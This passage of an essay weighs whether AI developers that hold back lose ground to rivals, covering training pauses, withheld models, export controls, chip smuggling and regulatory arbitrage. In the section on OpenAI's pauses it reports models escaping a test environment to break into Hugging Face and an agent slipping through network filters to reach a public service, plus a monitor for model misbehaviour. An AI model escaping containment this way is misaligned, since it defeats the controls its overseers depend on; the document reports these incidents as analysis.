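Anthropic's pledge was unusual because it could have been extremely expensive. Most voluntary commitments cost less, and companies still keep them unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises they made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

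A company that protects its models well but says little about it could get a low security score, so the study measures disclosure as much as conduct. OpenAI, the company with the most users, scored best, which would be surprising if keeping such promises ruined a business. But a large company also has more people to write the documents, and the promises did not require OpenAI to give up a product.

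Testing time is a better measure of restraint because testing directly delays a product. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days for evaluations that used to take months. People familiar with the process blamed the pressure to release models quickly, which looks like adaptation. OpenAI's explanation, also given in the 2025 framework, is that models now improve more often and without major new training runs, so it has built automated tests to keep up and reserves slower expert reviews for particular questions. Shorter tests aren't always worse, and outsiders can't tell how much safety OpenAI gave up without knowing what testers used to find in the extra months.

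### A model that knows less about hacking

The clearest measurement of a compliance gap outside training on opted-out websites comes from Moonshot, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its models. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

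Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The model kept the rest, so filtering did not make it harmless. But when a developer publishes its weights, filtering is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that training-based safeguards could almost certainly be removed for less than 1 percent of the cost of training a model. To restore filtered knowledge, someone has to find the material and train the model on it.

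Rivals do not seem to have gained much. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with public weights on a general index of progress. A security company that needs the best hacking model might still go elsewhere. Most customers would never notice the difference, so we can learn little from the example about restraint that makes a model worse at ordinary work.

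### A model kept from the public

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too good at hacking. It first gave access to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

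General customers therefore waited about two months. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If that is right, Anthropic could wait two months and still be ahead. A developer level with its rivals would have been more likely to lose ground by waiting, and one that was behind would have had no unusual capability to withhold.

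In the quarter when Anthropic restricted Mythos, its revenue grew about 144 percent over the previous quarter, according to figures Fortune took from the company's November securities filing. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale. But Anthropic may not have been able to serve many more customers, since it was short enough of computing power to buy expensive short-term contracts later that summer. In that case, the restriction cost it less than it appears. The announcement was also good publicity, because saying that a model is too powerful to release advertises its capabilities.

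### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on its newest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned run of this training.

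OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". When the company published this in August, many tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The only effect it quantified was that of a new monitoring system, which checks a model's internal activity and actions for signs of misbehaviour and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about 17 percent less of that work, because 20 units out of every 120 go to monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

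The second stop followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that work resumed at the beginning of October, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training.

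Neither case shows restraint alone. OpenAI was repairing systems that had failed, and carrying on could have led to another break-in just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The delay was therefore not simply a sacrifice of profit to principle. But OpenAI also went beyond repairs by requiring stronger evidence that a model was behaving as intended before training could proceed.

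### What did rivals gain?

Anthropic was the obvious beneficiary of the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic had previously dropped its pledge because rivals might race ahead, but now it was continuing while its largest rival stopped. In November the independent evaluator METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much its research was speeding up, which casts some doubt on whether the two companies really differed in the quality of their safeguards.

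Yet there is little sign that customers moved to Anthropic. Its revenue grew by about 47 percent in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one, down from 144 percent in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes most of the slowdown to weaker models. Quarterly revenue is also a poor measure of early effects, because a training pause delays future products but does not change those already on sale.

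If both pauses held OpenAI back for their full length, it lost about 25 days. By the formula in Gan's model, a developer 25 days behind two level rivals has a 32 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33.3 percent if it were level with them. This small difference matters when the prize is a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The postponed training run may have delayed OpenAI more than the pauses did.

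Later results don't suggest that OpenAI fell far behind. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models. In December, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody has published an estimate of where OpenAI would have been without the pauses.

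According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI said its decision to pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. It said this while proposing rules that would also bind its competitors, so it had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage.

### The Race to the Top

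Dario Amodei has long argued that competition can also favour safety, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, his example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic invested in it early, when it had no commercial use. Researchers joined the company because of it, and Amodei encouraged them to explain their choice to the laboratories they had turned down. Those laboratories then built their own interpretability teams. Anthropic lost a recruitment advantage, but more companies were studying interpretability. Customers could apply similar pressure by choosing the supplier they trust more.

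There is some evidence that when one developer adopts safety measures, others copy it. Anthropic's 2023 policy was the first of its kind, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters against questions about biological weapons. Imitation is a reasonable explanation because all this happened soon after Anthropic acted, but governments were also asking for such policies at the time.

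Holding back may also help a developer keep staff. Several of OpenAI's senior safety researchers had left before its August pause, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more would have left without it. If he is right, keeping those researchers made up for some of the time OpenAI lost. This could be a large benefit because experienced researchers are scarce, but Freedman was giving his opinion and did not cite a count of resignations.

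The evidence about customers is weaker. In Tsoy's model, businesses pay for safety that prevents accidents in their own operations. OpenAI's monitoring mainly protects people outside the company from models still in training. OpenAI chose to absorb the cost, which is at least consistent with customers being unwilling to pay for it.

Anthropic's growth is the most popular argument that restraint is good for business. Its quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year while it was turning away Chinese-owned customers, withholding Mythos and fighting the US government. This shows that a company can hold back to some degree and survive, but not that holding back helped Anthropic, or even that it cost the company nothing.

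Anthropic may have grown because its models are very good at writing code, and customers might have bought them just as eagerly from a less careful company. There is no company with the same engineers and no scruples to compare it with. Anthropic also pirated books and dropped its most restrictive promise before it could constrain the company, so a sceptic could say that it grew because it knew which kinds of restraint to give up.

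People discuss Anthropic because it succeeded, and may overlook careful developers that failed. Suppose ten careful start-ups had tried to reach the frontier and nine had run out of money. The survivor would look the same as Anthropic does now, but its success would be poor evidence of how much ground careful developers lose on average. One firm's revenue also can't show whether the industry as a whole has adapted.

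### When the customer punishes a refusal

Anthropic lost business in its dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude, which would have meant giving up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed in February 2026, and the supply-chain designation that followed also threatened the company's sales to military contractors.

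Competitors were ready to replace Anthropic. According to press reports, Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the department's terms. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within hours of the breakdown. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that its contract also excluded use for mass domestic surveillance and for directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. These limits sound similar to Anthropic's. The main difference is that OpenAI tied them largely to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

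In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided* (2026), employees at Google and OpenAI accused the department of playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that the other would give in. Fudenberg and Koh model the same pressure. The employees wrote that this tactic could work only if none of the companies knew where the others stood. They asked their employers to refuse the same two uses, but OpenAI signed anyway.

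The courts have not settled whether the government was entitled to do this. Their conflicting rulings in August and September concerned different laws. The district court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court upheld the designation under the other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

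On that reasoning, a supplier that keeps some control over how its models behave is less acceptable than one that gives it up, and a supplier needs that control to enforce any limit. Other government customers could adopt the same view. So far the financial damage is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. The company lists the dispute as a risk in its share prospectus, but its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

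## Who gains when only some sellers obey export controls?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. A company that turns away a Chinese buyer because of American export controls may also lose the order to someone else, such as a smuggler or a foreign supplier the controls don't cover. But sometimes no one else can fill the order, so no rival gains from the lost sale.

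The US Commerce Department's main controls, introduced in October 2022, cover powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. CEPA's *export controls the keys to forging a transatlantic tech shield* explains that the aim was to limit what China could manufacture as well as what it could buy. As of late 2026, Nvidia is barred from selling China its most advanced chips and needs a licence to sell it the H200, an older model. Since 19 November, suppliers also need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use controlled chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rules apply to American technology abroad, so they bind a Taiwanese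 factory or a Malaysian data centre that uses it. They cannot stop a Chinese chipmaker from selling at home. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers mostly answer to their own governments, which introduced narrower controls in 2023.

### Nvidia and Huawei

In the first few years of the controls, Nvidia's sales in China rose from $7.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to $17.1 billion three years later, according to its annual reports. Slower chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits contributed to the increase. But sales elsewhere grew so much faster that China's share of revenue halved, from 26 to 13 percent.

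The larger losses began in April 2025, when the government required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*. Revenue had been $57 billion a year earlier, so the increase implies a total of about $116 billion, of which the licensed Chinese sales made up only about 2 percent.

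Huawei took some of Nvidia's orders in China. Analysts at Bernstein put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 66 percent in 2024 and Huawei's at about 23 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company's share fell from 95 percent to 50 percent by May 2025 and to zero by that October, but he was lobbying to relax the controls at the time.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of the silicon dies inside Huawei's AI chips, through orders placed by other companies. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. If Allen is right, some of Huawei's apparent switch to Chinese manufacturers was evasion of export controls.

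The Chinese government also caused some of Nvidia's decline. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted the imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Nvidia could bear all this because it had other customers. For much of the period it could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it could sell chips to buyers in the United States when it could not sell them in China.

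### American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

Sales of chipmaking equipment are a better test of whether foreign suppliers gain, because Tokyo Electron of Japan competes directly with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. Between their 2022 and 2024 financial years, Applied's sales in China grew by about 40 percent, to $10.1 billion, and Lam's grew by less than 20 percent. Tokyo Electron's roughly doubled over a similar period. Those of ASML, a Dutch company, grew the most, from €2.9 billion to €10.2 billion.

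Tokyo Electron may well have won orders that American companies had to refuse. ASML's growth is weaker evidence of such a shift, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML was also filling earlier orders, and Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling equipment in case the rules tightened. The stockpiling helps explain why the American companies also sold more.

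American toolmakers have long complained that their foreign rivals face weaker rules. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt American standards or have the United States impose them, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The act would bring Dutch and Japanese companies closer to a common rule, but it would still not cover Chinese toolmakers.

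### What American suppliers lost

The most thorough study of sellers is *Securing Technological Leadership* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and other economists at the New York Federal Reserve and elsewhere. It examines what happened to American suppliers when the Commerce Department put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. It compares each supplier with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

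In the 20 days after an announcement, affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent more than overall market movements would explain. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across 156 suppliers. Over the following three years, their revenue was 8.6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and they employed 6.6 percent fewer people. Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

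The suppliers did not find new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. They also gave up business that the law still allowed, ending relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists 50 to 75 percent more often than before and forming at least 60 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would pass goods on to restricted companies or be listed next.

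The restricted Chinese companies coped better. They found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with it. This is evidence of selection, since sellers that could not supply these customers lost business and others gained it. But the sellers that gained were not necessarily less scrupulous, since a Japanese company that supplied these customers broke no American law.

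The size of the losses is uncertain. The $130 billion reflects investors' guesses over 20 days. For the results on revenue and jobs, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose share prices were hurt most by a listing other than the first. They report similar but less precise results with those suppliers included. The data end in 2022 or 2023, and many of the restricted companies made telecommunications and transport equipment. Few suppliers had nearly as many other customers waiting to buy as Nvidia has had since then.

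### Satellites after 1999

American satellite makers show what can happen over a longer period. In the 1990s, Loral and Hughes helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. It moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list, effective March 1999, making them subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A manufacturer then needed the State Department's approval to export a satellite or its parts, and often even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer.

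Ryan Zelnio calculated in The Space Review in 2006 that American companies' average share of the commercial satellite market had fallen from 83 percent before the change to 50 percent after it. A CSIS working group that measured share by revenue found a smaller fall, from 63 to about 42 percent.

Under ITAR, a single controlled American part could bring a whole foreign satellite under American rules. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore designed a satellite without such parts and marketed it as "ITAR-free". Its customers could use cheap Chinese rockets without American approval, and several did from 2005 onwards. The chip rule of November 2026 has a similar provision, which Morrison Foerster calls "see-through" because controlled American items remain covered even after a foreign company builds them into its own product. Foreign manufacturers could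 respond as Alcatel did, although replacing an Nvidia processor is much harder than replacing a satellite component.

ITAR seems to have been one cause of the lost market share, but not the only one. In a survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies blamed export controls for about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Worldwide revenue from making satellites was roughly $10 billion a year, so those sales would have been worth about 6 percentage points of market share, while the measured fall was between 21 and 33 points. The survey probably missed some losses, because companies may not have known about contracts they weren't invited to bid on. But the telecommunications crash after 2000 also reduced orders, and European governments had supported their own manufacturers for decades.

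The restrictions hurt Chinese companies too. China launched no Western-built commercial satellites between 1999 and 2005. The ITAR-free satellites turned out to contain some controlled American parts. Aeroflex, which supplied the parts, paid $8 million in 2013 to settle charges over its exports, and Thales Alenia dropped the product line. In 2014, the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept its ban on exports to China.

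### Who profits from smuggling

When Tokyo Electron fills an order that Applied Materials refused, Applied loses the sale. But when a chip is smuggled, Nvidia has usually been paid before someone diverts it. Smuggling hurts honest distributors and server makers, whose less careful competitors buy more chips and resell them at a higher price. A chipmaker therefore has weaker commercial reasons to stop smuggling than to stop a foreign rival from filling the orders it refuses.

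The main cases of 2025 and 2026 range from admitted crimes to untested accusations:

| Case | Goods | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | About $45 million of chip-design tools | The company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $140 million |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including attempted exports | The company and its owner pleaded guilty |
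| Applied Materials | About $126 million of chipmaking equipment | The company settled with the Commerce Department for $252 million |
| Super Micro associates | About $2.5 billion of technology | One of three defendants pleaded guilty |
| Owner of a California company | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested and accused |
| Megaspeed | At least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware bought, with no proven amount diverted | Under investigation and on a trade blacklist |

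The largest criminal case involves three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) says the alleged scheme began around October 2023. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, admitted four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Sun's plea does not prove the case against him. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the federal claim that a California businessman smuggled $300 million in servers to China.

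Megaspeed may turn out to be a larger case than any of these. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023. The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion when it blacklisted the company in November 2026, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

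At a Senate hearing in December, Huang conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But he said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, which had blocked some of the chipmaker's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

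The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the scale of the smuggling. Congress is considering a bill that would have the Commerce Department track chips after their sale. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes this bill and others.

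The Applied Materials settlement shows how strong the deterrent is for a large company. The penalty was $252 million, twice the value of the goods. If about half the price was profit, Applied gained about $63 million. The penalty would then make such a sale unprofitable on average only if the chance of being caught was above 25 percent. Individual smugglers also risk prison, which matters more to them than a fine their company can pay.

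### Do buyers that follow the rules fall behind?

Chinese developers face a similar problem, because one that uses only permitted chips may have to compete with another that buys smuggled ones.

DeepSeek is the best-known example of what a company can do with permitted chips. It reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a slower chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Moonshot also reported using H800s for Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But American officials have alleged that DeepSeek also obtained banned chips, and no court has ruled on this. Developers do not publish full lists of the chips they own, so researchers cannot compare the results of those that followed the rules with the results of those that broke them.

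An August 2025 report in the Financial Times comes closer to a fair comparison, because it concerns one company using two kinds of chip. According to the report, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The report relied on unnamed sources, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

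Richer Chinese developers had a third choice. Until November 2026, they could often lawfully rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they could not import. The compliance gap was therefore probably largest for organisations that could not afford to rent abroad or needed the machines at home. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found that some restricted universities had obtained Nvidia chips. Under the November rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the gap may soon widen for companies that relied on renting.

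### Refusing customers the law allows

Some sellers refuse more business than the law requires. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted it, though only under official scrutiny.

Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is a clearer case, because American law did not generally forbid selling chatbot access to, say, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. When the policy took effect in September 2025, an executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Amodei later put the cost at "several hundred million". A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 5 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue that quarter. The cost today could be much higher, since those customers would probably have increased their spending as others did.

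Some of the lost business went to American competitors. Trae, a coding tool owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, dropped Claude in November 2025 but continued to offer models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic lost a customer through its refusal, but ByteDance still had access to a leading American model. Chinese competitors benefited too. Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, offered Claude's users free usage and help with switching.

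Customers who are turned away can also come back under false identities. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. No court has tested the accusation. If it is true, the policy was better at keeping out customers who identified themselves honestly than those who lied.

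### Do the controls cost sellers more than they cost China?

Opponents say export controls give foreign rivals a huge market, and that those rivals can spend the proceeds on better products. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes a warning from Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. ASML similarly argues that cutting China off from its tools would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in selling to China, but the findings of Crosignani and colleagues on Chinese suppliers support their argument. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, which models the trade in ideas between countries, finds no motive for American controls if only consumption matters, so on that view the case for them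 has to rest on national security.

Supporters reply that a protected market is of limited use to a company that cannot make enough good chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, estimated in late 2025 that all the AI chips Huawei made that year would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to about 2 percent by 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, and his forecast depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve. But Liang's complaint about chips and DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei chips also suggest that the controls have slowed Chinese developers.

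Supporters of export controls have the stronger argument on AI chips so far. Nvidia more than doubled its revenue in a year with hardly any licensed sales to China, while Chinese developers still wanted more computing power than they could get. Opponents are more convincing about goods that foreign companies make equally well, such as the chipmaking tools that Tokyo Electron sells in competition with Applied Materials. Controls on chips and on chipmaking tools also depend on each other, because Huawei needs advanced tools to make the chips that would replace Nvidia's.

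The H200s in Hong Kong are awkward for both sides. Washington allowed the sales, partly because Huang had argued for months that American companies should keep the Chinese market, but Beijing blocked most of them, so relaxing the controls did not win the market back. Opponents of the controls can answer that Beijing might have been less determined to do without American chips if Washington had never restricted them, but China had been trying to build its own chip industry since long before 2022.

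## Do developers move to places with looser rules?

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where an activity happens, or who carries it out, so that a looser rule applies. Chinese developers did this when they rented chips abroad because they could not import them. A developer that does this may not be breaking any law, but it can gain the same advantage over Alder that Birch gains.

A company can avoid a rule by moving its operations, carrying out only the regulated step abroad, leaving that step to an exempt body such as a university, or keeping its product out of the strict market. AI developers have done all four. Self-driving cars offer the best evidence of what happens afterwards, because ten years have passed since Uber moved its cars out of California rather than apply for a permit.

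### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber began a trial of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without the permit that California required. The permit cost $150 and required the holder to disclose accidents in detail, according to The Verge Today (2016). California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Lincoln Daily News' *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* explains that Uber argued its cars fell outside this definition because someone was always monitoring them. The state disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars, but offered Uber a quick review if it applied for the permit.

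On 22 December Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) reports that self-driving cars there needed only the same registration as any other vehicle. The governor, Doug Ducey, had signed an order in 2015 to attract such tests, and he now criticised California's "burdensome" laws.

Uber later cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise kept two, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months after that change, on 18 March 2018, an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night.

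The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber's replacement system did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

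A California permit might not have prevented the crash. California required trained operators who actively monitored the car, prior testing in controlled conditions, and annual reports on how often the automation disengaged. The NTSB's list of California's conditions did not include a second operator or working emergency brakes, and Uber's operator in Tempe was already supposed to be watching the road. But an application would have given officials a chance to ask questions.

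The permit was not much of a burden either. By January 2019, 62 developers had one, and Uber had obtained one in March 2017. Only 16 developers had sent the federal government the safety report that it encouraged but did not require.

### Which company won?

Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, with two people in each car and a new safety department. Two years later it sold its self-driving division to a start-up called Aurora. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) reports that the deal valued the division at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before. Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

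Cruise had California's permission to run driverless taxis from 2021, but it failed too. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. State regulators suspended its permit and alleged that it had covered up details of the crash for more than two weeks. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. By then Cruise had lost more than $10 billion, according to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Losing permission to operate did far more damage to Cruise than the fine.

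Alphabet's Waymo tested in both states and outcompeted its rivals. By March 2026 it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In June it provided all of California's paid robotaxi rides, 315,000 a week, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. In August the state's regulator allowed it to expand. Waymo has also had accidents, and federal regulators opened investigations in January 2026 after one of its cars hit a child at low speed near a school.

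The company that moved to avoid a permit therefore lost, and the winner does most of its business in the stricter state. Three companies are too few to prove that caution helps a company succeed, especially since Waymo had started years earlier and had Alphabet's funding. Waymo also used Arizona's roads, so the looser state attracted careful developers as well as careless ones.

Developers of self-driving cars also face consequences for carelessness unusually fast, because a crash leaves a victim, a video and a police report, and officials can take the cars off the road within days. By contrast, a photographer may never find out that their pictures were used in a training set in another country.

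### Training in another country

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, found its watermark reproduced in some pictures made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI. Getty sued Stability in the British courts. Its main claim was that Stability had copied its photographs onto servers or computers in the UK during training (DLA Piper, 2025). Stability answered that all the training had taken place abroad, so British copyright law did not apply. Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial in June 2025 because it had too little evidence of training in the UK, according to Travers Smith.

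Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids importing or distributing. The term can include something made abroad if making it in the UK would have broken copyright. In November 2025, the High Court rejected this argument because the model does not store or reproduce the photographs. According to LexBlog, the judge added that offering the model for download in the UK would be unlawful if an appeal court decided it was an infringing copy. Training abroad would then no longer protect a developer that wanted British users.

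The case shows that where a model is trained can decide a lawsuit. It doesn't show that Stability chose the location for legal reasons, since American data centres had the chips it needed. Training abroad also didn't fully protect Stability from copyright law, because Getty sued it in the United States too.

### Letting a non-profit collect the data

Stability used part of LAION-5B as the data for Stable Diffusion. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled this list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images and published it in 2022. Stability had helped pay for the computing needed to assemble it.

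The arrangement matters because European copyright law lets non-profit research organisations copy material for data analysis even if the owner objects, while companies may do so only if the owner has not opted out. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building an earlier dataset. A Hamburg court ruled in September 2024 that the research exception covered the copying, even though companies could also use the dataset. LAION won again on appeal in December 2025.

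The critic Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "data laundering" in 2022. Another of his examples was a collection of more than ten million video clips that University of Oxford researchers had taken from the stock library Shutterstock. Meta used it to train a video generator.

A non-profit cannot remove all of a company's legal risk. LAION published links, so Stability had to download the images itself, and the Hamburg rulings concerned only LAION's copying. But LAION saved Stability the work of finding and sorting billions of pictures, and LAION faced the first lawsuit. The same exemption also supports research without a commercial sponsor, so abolishing it would hurt people who were not evading anything. To separate the two cases, German law denies the exemption to a research body if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. LAION gave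 its list to everyone, including Stability's rivals.

### Keeping a model out of Europe

In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported that the problem was EU data protection law, which limits training on Europeans' posts, rather than the EU AI Act. Meta still planned a British release, although the UK's data protection law was nearly identical, so it may have objected more to how European regulators applied the law than to the law itself.

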